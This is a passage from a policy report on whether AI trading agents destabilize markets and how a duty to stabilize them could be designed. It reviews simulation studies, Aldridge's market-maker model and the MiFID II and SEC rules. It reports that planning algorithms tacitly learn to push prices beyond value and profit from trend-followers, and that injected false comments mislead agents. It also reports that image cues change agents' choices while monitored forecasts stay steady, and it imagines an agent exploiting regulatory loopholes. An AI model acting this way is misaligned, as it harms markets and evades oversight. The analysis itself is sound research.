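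In other sessions, 12 copies of one model traded with 12 of another. GPT-4o mini's typical error was 10.3 when it traded only with copies of itself and 7.3 in mixed markets, while DeepSeek V3's rose from almost zero to 1.4. Some mixed markets did about as badly as markets made up only of the worse model, so sensible traders don't necessarily restrain the rest.

Nobody in this market could borrow or sell short, so falling prices never forced anyone to sell. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about how agents arrive at a wrong price than about crashes like those of 2010 or October 2025.

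### Instructions that calm a market or inflate it

Ouyang and Sui then changed the prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do. They listed 20 tendencies that economists associate with bubbles and, for each, wrote one instruction that strengthened it and another that weakened it. Every agent in the market received the same instruction. The paper gives no unit for the results, but they are almost certainly average prices, with 17.0 as the price under the ordinary prompt.

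| Tendency | Price when strengthened | Price when weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing price trends instead of news | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Buying an overpriced share to resell it for more | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Believing that a new era justifies high prices | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Extrapolating instead of relying on the share's value | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Fear of losses | 14.1 | 16.8 |

Telling agents not to extrapolate cut the overpricing from 3.0 to 0.7, while telling them to chase trends nearly tripled it. About half of the weakening instructions had no statistically clear effect.

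Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require calming instructions in the prompts of commercial trading agents. This would be cheap and could work before a crisis starts. But whoever controls the prompt can just as easily write opposite instructions, and a firm that profits from trends has a reason to do so. Instructions also don't give an agent the money it needs to buy when markets fall.

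In the last row of the table, stronger loss aversion kept the price closest to 14, presumably because loss-averse agents wouldn't pay 20 for a share worth 14. But in a crash, the same aversion could make agents sell early or refuse to buy. Regulators would have to test an instruction in both rising and falling markets, and Ouyang and Sui's design mostly produced rising ones.

Language models also respond to text and pictures that nobody meant as instructions. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had models choose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing unrelated images. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' stated estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good. A supervisor who monitored only the agents' forecasts would have missed the change in their choices.

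### What agents learn from their rewards

The behavior of an agent trained by reinforcement learning depends on its reward function, the formula that scores its actions, rather than on a prompt that can be edited. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained agents on hourly prices of three crypto tokens from March 2024 to February 2026. All three tokens had their worst hour during the crash of 10 October 2025. Each agent could be uninvested, half invested or fully invested.

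Every agent earned a reward for profit relative to volatility, and paid a penalty for trading costs and for holding tokens during a crash. Aldridge and colleagues then added different terms to make three types:

- A "rational" agent paid extra penalties for volatility and for frequent trading.
- A "manipulator" received a bonus for trading often and gave little weight to later profits.
- A "herd-follower" received a bonus for holding a token that had recently risen and for staying out of one that had fallen.

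The herd-followers had the most frequent bad spells, meaning hours in which they lost more than 2%, but these were short. The manipulators had the fewest, but theirs lasted longest. The experiment measured only the agents' own losses, not market stress, because the agents traded at historical prices that their orders could not affect. The results also come from one training run per configuration, and the researchers judged them partly by eye.

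On two of the three tokens, one version of the rational agent learned to hold nothing, a training failure that matters for anyone designing a duty. Holding nothing is an effective way to avoid losses, though Aldridge and colleagues treat the result as a technical fault caused by too strong a penalty on volatility. A developer who wants an agent to buy in a crash has to reward buying, or at least penalize staying out of the market. This reward function instead penalized every agent for holding tokens when prices collapsed.

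Learning by trial and error can also make agents withdraw money too readily. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, AI investors had to decide whether to take their money out of a fund early. Withdrawals hurt those who stayed, as in a bank run. When the fund's investment could default, agents trained by reinforcement learning withdrew too often, even when staying paid better on average. After a few bad outcomes, they stopped choosing to stay, so they never got the evidence that would have corrected them.

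Language models mostly avoided this mistake because they reasoned about average outcomes. They had trouble when the right choice depended on what everyone else would do. Identical models then formed different beliefs about the others, and nobody could predict how many would withdraw. They became more consistent when each received slightly different private information about the fund, so giving agents different data doesn't always make them act differently.

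### Speculators that exploit trend-followers

More capable learning agents may cause the fall themselves. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes experiments by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which a few well-informed speculators trade alongside trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The speculators are reinforcement-learning algorithms with a planning component that estimates how a trade now will affect later opportunities.

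Suppose bad news lowers the value of the invented company's shares from $10.00 to $9.50. Speculators who used only the news would sell until the price reached $9.50. The planning algorithms keep selling together until it reaches $9.20. Trend-followers then sell because the price is falling, which pushes it down to $8.80. The algorithms buy from the trend-followers and profit as the price returns to $9.50. In Goldstein's own example, the price rises too far after good news and then falls back. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, says the algorithms learn to do this in both directions.

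The scheme is hard to sustain because each speculator has an incentive to get out before the others. The algorithms sustained it with trading rules triggered by price movements, without communicating or being told to cooperate. Simpler algorithms that only reacted to past results did not learn the scheme, but they learned to trade less aggressively against each other, which made the market less liquid.

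According to Dou, the destabilizing strategies appear when trend-following is strong. Ouyang and Sui's language models extrapolate, so they could act as the trend-followers. If households used agents like those while trading firms used planning algorithms, the two could reinforce each other, though neither study tested the combination. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) uses mathematics to reach a related conclusion, that trading against trend-followers may not be profitable.

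This behavior could also defeat the purpose of a carelessly written stabilizing duty. At $8.80 the speculators are buying after a sharp fall, as the duty would require. An inspector who counted only those purchases would credit them with ending a panic they had caused.

### Herding from shared models and shared data

Agents might sell at the same moment because they run on the same model, they read the same news, or their owners set the same risk limits.

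In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and recorded their orders. They removed the part of each order that the gap between price and value could explain, since agents ought to agree about that. The remainders were still correlated across models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. This suggests that a firm can't do much to reduce herding by switching suppliers, though seven models is a small sample.

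These leftover tendencies don't seem to be independent, so they don't fully cancel out in a large crowd. Ross and colleagues estimated that averaging across models removes only about half of the variation, however many models are included. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites another measurement, in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

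Ross and colleagues studied shared data by simulating a market in which a share's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. When the agents saw the correct value, having more of them in the market made the price follow it more closely. They correctly sold together when the value dropped.

The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only language models, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were harmless. So agents that think alike correct prices faster when their information is good and distort them more when it is bad. A rule against selling together would also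 have blocked the useful selling.

### Herding from shared risk limits

Shared limits can cause mass selling even when agents disagree about everything else. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents managing households' savings. The simulated agents are simple rules whose views are set to be as similar as those measured in real language models. They hold shares in 20 large American companies, with underlying returns taken from 1990–2022.

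Each agent shifts money towards shares it favors, but a daily risk check may override that choice. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% of them halve their holdings once a client's savings have fallen 15% from their peak.

#### The monoculture floor

Kohli first asks how many independent investors the agents' views amount to. If the views of any two agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, a very large crowd of them behaves like 1/*ρ* independent investors. Kohli's formula for the correlation is

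*ρ* = (1 − *h*) × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *H*].

Here *h* is the part of an agent's view that comes from the client's own circumstances, which Kohli sets at 40%. The variable *c* is the part of the models' views that all models share, and its value of 48% comes from Ross and colleagues. *H* is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, which measures how concentrated the market is. It is 0.66 for consumer chatbots, because one supplier has about 80% of the use.

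This gives a correlation of 0.49, so the agents' views are worth about as much as those of two independent investors, whether they serve a million clients or a hundred million. With countless equally small suppliers, *H* would fall to zero, but the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5, because changing suppliers can't remove what all the models have in common. Kohli calls this limit the monoculture floor.

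#### The synchronized-liquidation multiplier

The other calculation concerns automatic selling. Suppose bad news lowers prices by 1%, and this triggers sales that lower them by another *κ*%. Those losses trigger more sales, which lower prices by *κ*²%, and so on. The total fall is 1/(1 − *κ*) percent, which is 1.25% if *κ* is 0.2, 2% if it is 0.5, and 5% if it is 0.8. If *κ* is 1, the selling never stops. The fund in the earlier example had reached that point in the thinner market, where its second forced sale was as large as its first.

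*κ* is larger when agents manage more of the market, when more of them have selling rules, when those rules trigger more selling for a given loss, and when each sale moves the price further. In Kohli's full simulation it stays small, because selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. Even so, with agents managing 5% of the market, their trading pushed the index down by 1.4% or more in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This loss was about 1.5 to 1.9 times what Kohli found for older automated advisers that had the same views and reviewed each client once a month.

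#### Why different views did not help

Kohli tried several changes and measured each one's effect on the tail loss.

| Change | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers instead of one dominant supplier | No measurable change |
| Views that depend more on the client (*h* of 80%) | 6% larger |
| Strong random variation in each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
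| Capping agents' trading once it becomes heavy | 35% smaller |
| Varying the settings of the selling rules | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

When AI agents trade on their views of companies, they mostly move money from one share to another. An agent that rates one company above another might sell $1,000 of the second to buy the first. If millions of agents make the same trade, one share rises and the other falls, but the index barely moves. A risk rule that cuts a client's holdings in 20 shares from $10,000 to $8,000 sells $100 of each. When the same level of volatility triggers that rule for every client, all the shares fall together, regardless of how the agents rate the companies.

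When the settings vary, one client's rule triggers sales at lower volatility than another's, so the sales come at different times. This worked best for rules based on volatility, where it cut the tail loss by 65%. For rules based on a client's losses, slower trading worked better, cutting the tail loss by 34%. The three changes together had no measurable cost for clients, and the reduction stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli varied the market assumptions.

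Diversification failed partly because of how Kohli built the agents. They have modest preferences among shares and can't react to a frightening headline by selling everything. Kohli also tested what happens when false information turns their views against the whole market. A false, pessimistic signal lowered the index by about 1.2% when it reached every supplier's agents, and having ten equal suppliers made no difference. When it reached only one supplier's agents, the index fell by 1.05% if that supplier was dominant and 0.19% if it was one of ten. Diversification therefore protects a market from one supplier's mistake but gives almost no protection when all suppliers make the same mistake.

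Kohli also replayed historical crashes with agents managing a tenth of the market. The agents deepened the fast crash of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points but reduced the slower decline of 2008 by 1.5 points, because they had sold early and were buying again before the bottom. The agents are therefore dangerous mainly in fast crashes.

### What a duty could do about each kind of herding

Shared risk limits are the easiest to deal with in advance. Regulators could require firms to vary their limits and to slow down large sales. Kohli's results suggest that this duty not to amplify the fall could remove much of the selling before anyone needs to absorb it. Dealers obliged to buy would then have less to absorb and would need less headroom.

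Selling driven by shared data is harder to address with a duty to buy. Buying helps only if the bad news is false, and agents can't reliably check that while every source they read repeats the same claim. Time to establish the facts may help more than a forced purchase, which is an argument for circuit breakers designed for AI agents.

If agents share models, those that ought to buy may have the same unfavorable forecast as those that are selling. A duty to buy that excuses any agent with a bad forecast would then excuse nearly all of them at once. The duty would have to apply despite the forecast, up to a loss the owner had agreed to in advance. Requiring models from different suppliers would be a useful precaution against faults, but it would be a mistake to rely on it to ensure that some agents buy.

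### How far simulated markets resemble real ones

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because being in a laboratory doesn't itself change how an algorithm behaves. But a reinforcement-learning agent gets its strategy from the market in which it trains, and a laboratory market may not resemble a real one. Goldstein's planning algorithms learned to exploit trend-followers in a market that researchers had filled with them, and nobody knows how many trend-followers a real market will contain once AI agents are common.

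The simulations also leave out most of what dealers do in a crash. Ross and colleagues' market maker always quotes a spread of 0.5% and can't run out of money. Ouyang and Sui's market has no dealer, and Kohli replaces dealers with a formula for how far prices move. These models can show why agents sell, but not whether a duty would keep a dealer buying, or for how long.

Comparisons within a simulation are more trustworthy than its absolute numbers. When the same agents trade in the same market with two different prompts, the prompt probably caused the difference in results. An estimate such as the extra 8.6 points in 2020 depends on assumptions about liquidity that no one can yet check, because there is almost no data on agents' trading. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, raises the more basic concern that people may be unable to predict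 how AI agents will act because the agents represent the world so differently. If he is right, tests on today's agents will be a poor guide to how later agents behave.

*Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models will act as portfolio managers, and the researchers will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules under the same conditions. The researchers want to see how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to a poster for the project, they also aim to examine amplification under stress and try out ways of shaping the agents' behavior, both of which bear directly on a stabilizing duty.

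The comparison with fixed rules is useful because rule-based managers also sell together when they share a limit. Without that comparison, the researchers might blame language models for selling that any automated manager would have done. As of its last update on 4 June 2026, the project was still under way and had announced no results. Its agents are portfolio managers, not dealers, so it will probably show more about who sells in a crash than about who could be made to buy.

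## Whether profit-seeking agents will stabilize a market: a worked model

In November 2026 Irene Aldridge, a researcher at Cornell Tech, published a model in which profit-seeking agents never trade against the crowd unless somebody pays them to. The model, in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, conflicts with the view that profitable speculation offsets other shocks and so steadies prices. *Speculative Dynamics and the Role of Feedback Traders* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, 1990) traces that view to the economist Milton Friedman. If he was right, profit-seeking agents should buy when a panic pushes prices too low and sell later, so AI agents would stabilize markets without any duty to do so.

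### A market run by a formula

Prices in Aldridge's market come from an automated market maker, a formula that many crypto exchanges use instead of dealers and an order book. Investors put two assets into a pool, and anyone can swap one for the other as long as the product of the two quantities in the pool stays the same.

Suppose a pool holds 200,000 shares of the invented company and $2 million in cash, which makes the price $10. A trader who pays in $10,000 receives 995 shares, and the price rises to $10.10. Bigger trades move the price much more. *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (Maymin, 2026) gives an example in which a deposit equal to 10% of one side of the pool moves the price by 21%.

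A pool like this always offers a price, so it fully meets a duty to stay in the market. But its formula keeps lowering the price as people sell, no matter how far it has already fallen.

Trading takes place in periods. In each one, news moves the price up or down at random, typically by 1%. Herd-followers buy if the price rose in the last period and sell if it fell. Together they trade $3,000 a period, which moves the price by 0.3%. (Aldridge uses abstract units, with price impact and noise both set to 1 and the herd to 0.3. Here a unit of price is 1% and a unit of trade is $10,000.)

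The remaining traders want to make money and can choose what to do. Riders trade in the direction of the last price move, leaners trade against it, and the rest stay out. Riders and leaners close their positions one period later and pay a fee of 0.2% for the round trip, or $20 on $10,000.

### Why leaning loses money and riding attracts company

Suppose the price has just risen. The herd buys, adding 0.3%, and a leaner sells. The pool fills each period's orders in random order, so on average the leaner sells halfway through the herd's push and is down 0.15% by the end of the period. It then has to buy back. If the price has kept rising, the herd buys again and the leaner loses another 0.15% before it buys back. If the price has turned, the herd sells and the leaner recovers its 0.15%. News can help or hurt the leaner, but its average effect is zero.

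So the leaner either loses 0.3% or breaks even, and pays the fee either way. With no riders in the market, the next move is in the same direction as the last 62% of the time, because the herd's push makes this slightly more likely. The leaner's average loss before the fee is therefore 62% of 0.3%, or about 0.185%. A rider takes the opposite position, so it earns an average of about 0.185% before its fee, which is slightly less than the fee itself.

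Riding a trend becomes more profitable when others do it too. Riders can't profit from their own effect on the price, since they undo it when they close their positions. But when the price changes direction, they all close old positions and open new ones, and both trades push the price in the new direction. That direction is then more likely to last until the next period, when the riders follow it.

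| Traders who ride | Chance that the direction continues | Rider's average profit on $10,000, after the fee | Average length of a falling run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | −$1.46 | 2.62 periods |
| 21% | 67% | $0.00 | 3.00 periods |
| 50% | 70% | $1.08 | 3.36 periods |
| All | 72% | $1.64 | 3.59 periods |

A falling run is a series of consecutive periods in which the price falls. Riders lose money and give up below 21%, but above it they make money and others copy them.

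Aldridge simulated agents that learn by trial and error, shifting gradually toward whatever pays best. When 15% of them started as riders, fewer than 1% were riding at the end. When 40% started as riders, 98% ended up riding. Leaners made up 15% of the agents at the start of both runs and had almost disappeared by the end. Both runs used the same agents, rules and fee, so a regulator who tested these agents in a market with few riders would have approved them.

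A fee above about 0.216% can drive riders out, since riding then loses money even if everybody does it. But no uniform fee makes anyone lean, because leaning loses money even before the fee. Paying everybody to trade wouldn't help either, because riding would still earn more than leaning.

### Dealers who are paid to lean

Aldridge then adds market makers. They take the same side as leaners, selling when the herd buys and buying when it sells, but they earn a spread of 0.2% instead of paying a fee. If there are no riders and the market makers absorb the whole herd's trades, they lose 0.15% on their positions and make a net profit of 0.05%. Falling runs then last 2.00 periods on average, the same as runs of heads in coin tosses.

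Market makers stabilize the market only by interrupting new trends. Once a fall is under way, a market maker buys from the herd in each period but also sells what it bought in the period before, so the two trades cancel. The fast traders in the 2010 flash crash had the same limitation because they held nothing for long.

Aldridge next cuts the riders' fee to 0.12%. Riding is then always profitable, so the outcome depends on how much money riders have. Market makers earn a profit as long as riders' capital is below 0.51 units ($5,100 in the example). Above that, trends last long enough that market makers' losses exceed the spread, and they all leave at once. The average falling run then jumps from 3.00 periods to 3.37.

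The market makers don't return when rider capital falls back to 0.50. Each market maker's trades help break up trends, which reduces the others' losses. A market maker that returns alone gets no such help, so it waits until rider capital is below 0.21. The gap between 0.51 and 0.21 equals the amount of herd trading that the market makers can absorb. In Aldridge's simulation, gradual learners left later, at about 0.6, and returned later, at about 0.1, because they had little to gain by changing near the thresholds.

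### What it costs to make them stay

The paper doesn't consider forcing market makers to stay, so the figures in this table are this report's own calculations from the paper's formulas, with the same spread of 0.2 and rider fee of 0.12. Profits are per unit absorbed, so 0.01 means $1 on $10,000.

| Rider capital | Market maker's profit if all must stay | Market maker's profit if it stays alone | Falling run with all of them | Falling run with none |
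|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.0068 | −0.0080 | 2.81 periods | 3.26 periods |
| 0.6 | −0.0043 | −0.0129 | 3.14 periods | 3.44 periods |
| 1.0 | −0.0143 | −0.0164 | 3.50 periods | 3.59 periods |

With rider capital at 0.6, the duty costs each market maker 0.0043 per unit absorbed, or 43 cents on $10,000, which is about 2% of the spread it earns. The duty shortens the average falling run from 3.44 periods to 3.14. But a single small market maker that had to stay while the rest left would lose three times as much and hardly affect the price, so a duty should cover either most of the market-making capacity or none of it.

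The case for compulsion is strongest at 0.4. If the market makers have already left, none of them will come back alone, but all of them make money if they come back together. A temporary order to return would cost them nothing on average, and they would stay after the regulator lifted it.

In this model, the duty becomes more expensive and less useful as trend-following money increases. At 1.0, it costs more than three times as much as at 0.6 and shortens the falling run by less than a third as much.

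### Paying for stability through fees

An exchange can pay market makers instead of compelling them. A maker rebate pays traders when their standing offers lead to a trade. According to *Pricing Liquidity in Electronic Markets*, a review for the British government, exchanges fund the rebate with a taker fee on those who accept the offers. Unlike a uniform fee, this combination charges riders and pays market makers, and no one has to decide who is stabilizing the market.

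With rider capital at 0.6, a rebate of 0.0043 would be just enough to keep the market makers from leaving. If they had already left, bringing the first one back would take a rebate of 0.0129. A taker fee works better in the model. If the exchange raised the riders' fee from 0.12 to a little over 0.213, riding would become unprofitable, the market makers would return voluntarily, and falling runs would shorten to 2.00 periods.

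Real rebates may not work this well, because competition can cancel them. In *Subsidizing Liquidity*, Malinova and Park (2015) found that after the Toronto Stock Exchange changed its fees, traders who posted offers adjusted their prices, and those who accepted the offers paid the same as before once fees were included. If market makers pass a rebate on by narrowing their quotes, they have no more reason to stay in a crash than they would without it.

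Rebates are also small. Before a 2015 experiment with 14 stocks, Nasdaq paid rebates of about 0.29 cents a share and charged takers 0.30 cents, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Stock exchange rebates*. The dealer in the earlier crash example lost 35 cents a share. High rebates had also attracted traders mainly interested in exploiting the fees. American exchanges will have even less to pay out because the SEC has cut the maximum they may charge for access to a quote to 0.1 cents a share for most stocks. FindKnowDo's *SEC Extends Compliance Deadlines for Tick-Size and Access-Fee Rules* reports that the SEC postponed the deadline to November 2027.

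The Toronto Stock Exchange has another way to pay for a market maker's duties. *Cross-subsidizing liquidity* (Foley, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the exchange bundled assignments in large stocks with assignments in small ones, so that a firm could use its profits on the large stocks to cover its costs on the small ones. This works when the unprofitable stocks are few and small, but in a general crash firms lose money on the large stocks too.

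### Why volatility does not reveal herding

A regulator who wants to step in before market makers leave has to know whether market participants are herding. Aldridge shows that the regulator can't determine this from the usual statistics.

Suppose one market contains only traders who follow the herd, and another of the same size contains only traders who lean against the last price move. In both, their trades push the price by 1% each period, as much as a typical piece of news. Half of these pushes are up and half are down, so the two markets have the same volatility, the same number of large losses and the same turnover. But a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the herding market and 1.19 in the other. A rule that limits volatility or trading volume would treat the two markets alike.

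The two markets differ in the order of their returns. After a fall, the price usually falls again in the herding market and rises in the leaning market. A simple test is to count how often the price moves the same way twice in a row, and to suspect herding if this happens more than half the time.

How many observations this takes depends on the push, *β*, relative to the typical news move, *s*. To keep the chance of a wrong answer below *δ*, the count needs at most 9(*s*/*β*)² ln(1/*δ*) observations. No test of any kind can manage with fewer than ½(*s*/*β*)² ln(1/(4*δ*)). For a 5% chance of error, the formulas give these numbers:

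| Push relative to news | No test works with fewer than | The simple count needs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 2,700 |

Halving the push quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. In a market that never closes, 300 hourly prices take twelve and a half days to collect, and 2,700 take sixteen weeks. The program that sold futures in May 2010 ran for thirteen minutes before the pause. Prices recorded every second would accumulate fast enough, but at that speed trades bounce between the bid and the offer, which looks like leaning.

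Watching each agent's losses would not help either. A herd-follower in the model sells half of its maximum holding after each fall, so after two falls it holds nothing. Its own losing streaks therefore can't last more than two periods, even though its sales lengthen the fall for everyone else. This explains why the herd-followers' losing streaks were so short in the companion experiments.

A more serious problem with the simple count is that other models predict the opposite result. Suppose good news makes a share worth $1 more, and leaning traders sell as the price rises. Cutler and colleagues point out that the price then reacts incompletely at first, perhaps rising 60 cents today and 40 cents tomorrow. Two rises in a row would count as evidence of herding, although leaning caused them. In the same paper's numerical example, more short-term trend-following made returns more volatile but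 cut the correlation between one return and the next from 0.022 to 0.014, so the sign count would have suggested less herding when there was more.

Chau, Deesomsak and Lau, in *Investor Sentiment and Feedback Trading*, note that theories of trend-following disagree about the sign of this correlation. They discuss Sentana and Wadhwani's *Feedback Traders and Stock Return Autocorrelations*, which used a century of daily American share prices. It found that successive returns tended to move in the same direction when volatility was low and in opposite directions when it was high, especially after prices had fallen. Sentana and Wadhwani attribute these reversals to trend-followers, but anyone applying Aldridge's test would attribute them to leaners.

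The disagreement arises because the two models include different investors. In Sentana and Wadhwani's model, rational investors take the other side of the trend-followers' positions and demand compensation for the risk, which affects later returns. Aldridge's pool has no such investors. A regulator should therefore treat the count as a reason to look at who is trading, not as enough to reach a conclusion. In the real crypto prices that Aldridge and colleagues used, a regulator would have found little with the count anyway, because one hour's return had no statistically significant link to the next. Bad hours still clustered, but this was because volatility came in bursts, which the model rules out.

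### What an outside price changes

Leaning against the herd fails in the model largely because nothing brings the price back. The herd's trades move the price permanently, and the asset never pays anything that would prove the herd wrong. Some real markets are like this. Maymin describes tokens on Bittensor, a network for AI services, that trade only in their own pools and have no other price.

Most pools do have an outside price. If shares cost $10.50 in the pool and $10.00 on another exchange, a trader can lean at a profit by selling in the pool and buying outside. *Arbitrage on Decentralized Exchanges* (He, Yang and Zhou, 2025) cites an estimate that such trades make up over 25% of volume on the five largest exchanges of this type on Ethereum, a crypto network. *Second Thoughts* (2026) cites an estimate that they earned traders $233.8 million over 19 months.

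An outside price also weakens the case for a high taker fee. In He, Yang and Zhou's model, nobody corrects a price gap smaller than the pool's fee, so a fee that deters riders also deters the traders who would correct the gap.

Aldridge acknowledges that an outside price could draw in the missing traders who lean against price moves. The model therefore describes a pool poorly on an ordinary day. It better describes a market whose prices are no longer tied to prices elsewhere, such as the market for exchange-traded funds on the morning of 24 August 2015.

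### Speculators who start the trend

Giving an asset a definite value doesn't guarantee stability either. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that rational speculators may make the price of such an asset more volatile by buying ahead of trend-followers. Goldstein's planning algorithms found a similar strategy by themselves.

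Arnold and Brunner (2012), in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, set out the argument step by step. Suppose good news raises an asset's expected payout from $10 to $11. Speculators learn this on day 1 and everyone else on day 2. Trend-followers buy one day after a rise, and respond to it a third as strongly as other investors respond to a gap between price and value. The formulas then give these prices:

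| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout follows day 2, no speculators | $10.00 | $11.00 | – |
| Payout follows day 2, with speculators | $11.50 | $11.50 | – |
| Payout follows day 3, no speculators | $10.00 | $11.00 | $11.33 |
| Payout follows day 3, with speculators | $11.00 | $11.00 | $11.00 |

If the payout comes after day 2, speculators push the price up on day 1, which makes the trend-followers buy on day 2. Having started this trend, the speculators then trade against it, selling to the trend-followers at $11.50 although the asset will pay only about $11. They need the extra 50 cents because the exact payout is still uncertain.

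Adding one more day of trading reverses the result. The trend-followers have no new rise to follow on day 3, so they sell what they bought before the payout. Speculators can therefore take the other side on day 2 without risk, which keeps the price at $11 instead of letting it overshoot to $11.33. The same speculators with the same motives can amplify a trend or prevent one, depending on when the trend-followers trade. So theory alone can't show whether profit-seeking agents will stabilize a market.

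Aldridge's results also depend on how long traders hold their positions. Holding for longer helps riders, but leaners lose more because the price tends to keep moving against them. By this report's calculation, a lone rider that held for two periods instead of one would earn 0.229% before the 0.2% fee, and so would profit even without other riders. The reassuring result that a market starting with few riders ends up with almost none would then no longer hold.

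### Fixed spreads and firms that can't go bankrupt

Market makers in the model leave because they can't widen their spread beyond 0.20. Even with unlimited rider capital, their average loss never exceeds 0.217, so a spread of 0.22 would keep them in the market. Investors would see a slightly wider spread instead of a sudden collapse.

Real market makers can widen their spreads, but *A Century of Market Reversals* notes that they want more compensation when they expect higher volatility. A tenth more would not be enough in a crash. In the model, volatility never changes, and market makers care only about their average profit.

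The agents in the model also can't go bankrupt, which makes the duty's cost look far too low. The duty costs an average of 43 cents on a $10,000 position, but news typically changes the position's value by $100 in a single period. A firm that prepares only for a move twice that size needs $200 in reserve, more than 400 times the average cost.

Actual crashes are worse. In Aldridge and colleagues' crypto data, the token Ethereum Classic lost more than a quarter of its value in one hour on 10 October 2025, about 37 times the typical move. A market maker that had to buy $10,000 of it at the start of that hour would have been down about $2,800 by the end, in return for a $20 spread.

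## Writing and enforcing a stabilizing duty

A dealer that could lose $2,800 in an hour for a $20 spread will try to comply with an order to keep buying as cheaply as the wording allows. If the standard is vague, such as NYSE's "fair and orderly market", the dealer can withdraw and argue afterwards that staying wasn't reasonably practicable, while a precise rule lets it do the minimum the text requires.

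### Stub quotes and the limits that replaced them

The ban on stub quotes took effect in December 2010. The SEC (2010) explained that such quotes had let market makers "nominally comply" with their duty when they did not want to supply liquidity.

NYSE Arca had an order type that let dealers meet a quoting duty with prices far from the market. The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes* (2010) describes this "standard Q" order, which bid one cent and offered at twice the previous day's closing price. For a share that had closed at $10, the dealer would buy at $0.01 and sell at $20. An inspector who checked only for a bid and an offer would have found the dealer in compliance.

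The limits of 8% and 20% that now apply to DMMs date from this reform, which covered all registered market makers in exchange-listed shares. For most smaller companies the limit was 30%, so a dealer could bid $6.99 when the best bid was $9.98. Nobody sent the SEC a comment on the proposals, which suggests that the rule cost dealers little, since they usually object to expensive ones.

Nasdaq, for example, offered to enter the required quotes for its market makers automatically. Suppose its software bids $9.19, which is 8% below the best bid of $9.98. If the best bid then falls to $9.57, the automatic bid is only 4% below it, so the software cancels that bid and enters a new one at $8.81. As long as the price falls gradually, the software keeps lowering its bid before anyone sells to it, so the market maker never buys a share through these quotes.

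That bid would be filled only if all the better bids disappeared at once, as they did in many stocks on 6 May 2010. The seller would then receive $9.19 instead of a cent. The reform therefore met its stated aim of preventing trades at absurd prices, but it did little to add buyers to a falling market.

With a narrower limit of 1%, the dealer would have to bid at least $9.89 and would often end up buying. But American firms choose whether to register as market makers, and a firm that finds the duty too expensive can give up the registration and keep trading. European legislators tried to prevent this by making the duty depend on how a firm trades.

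### The European rule for algorithmic market makers

MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities trading, has applied since January 2018. Its Article 17 requires firms that make markets with algorithms to do so for a set part of the trading day. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578* (2017) sets out the details.

The rule applies to an investment firm that trades with its own money and posts simultaneous bids and offers of comparable size at competitive prices. It takes effect once the firm has done this in at least one instrument on one exchange for at least half of the continuous trading hours on half of the trading days in a month. In a month with 20 trading days of eight and a half hours each, the threshold is four and a quarter hours a day on ten days. The firm must then sign an agreement with the exchange to keep quoting for at least half of every trading day.

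So the duty mostly requires firms to continue what they already do, and a firm can avoid it in several ways. It can quote for four hours every day, or all day on only nine days. It can quote for a third of each day on each of three exchanges. It can also bid for 100 shares while offering 300, because sizes that differ by more than 50% don't count as comparable. An AI agent told by its owner to minimize the cost of regulation could easily find all of these options.

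Firms that do sign can choose which half of the day to quote, so, like DMMs, they can meet their obligation before an afternoon crash begins. The exchange decides how wide a spread counts as competitive, and it has a commercial reason to allow wide ones because the market makers are its customers.

The regulation distinguishes three states of the market:

| Market conditions | Who declares them | Duty to quote | Incentives |
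|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nobody needs to | At least half the day | The exchange may offer them |
| Stressed | The exchange, using its own thresholds for sudden changes in price and volume | Unchanged | The exchange must offer them for liquid shares and funds, and for certain related futures and options |
| Exceptional | The exchange, or the firm if the problem is its own | Suspended | No requirement |

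The extra incentives for stressed markets, often lower fees, were meant to keep large numbers of market makers from suddenly withdrawing, but they don't seem to have worked. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, consulted exchanges and trading firms for its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021). It found that the rules had made fast market making more predictable in normal conditions but had done little for liquidity in stressed markets or in rarely traded instruments.

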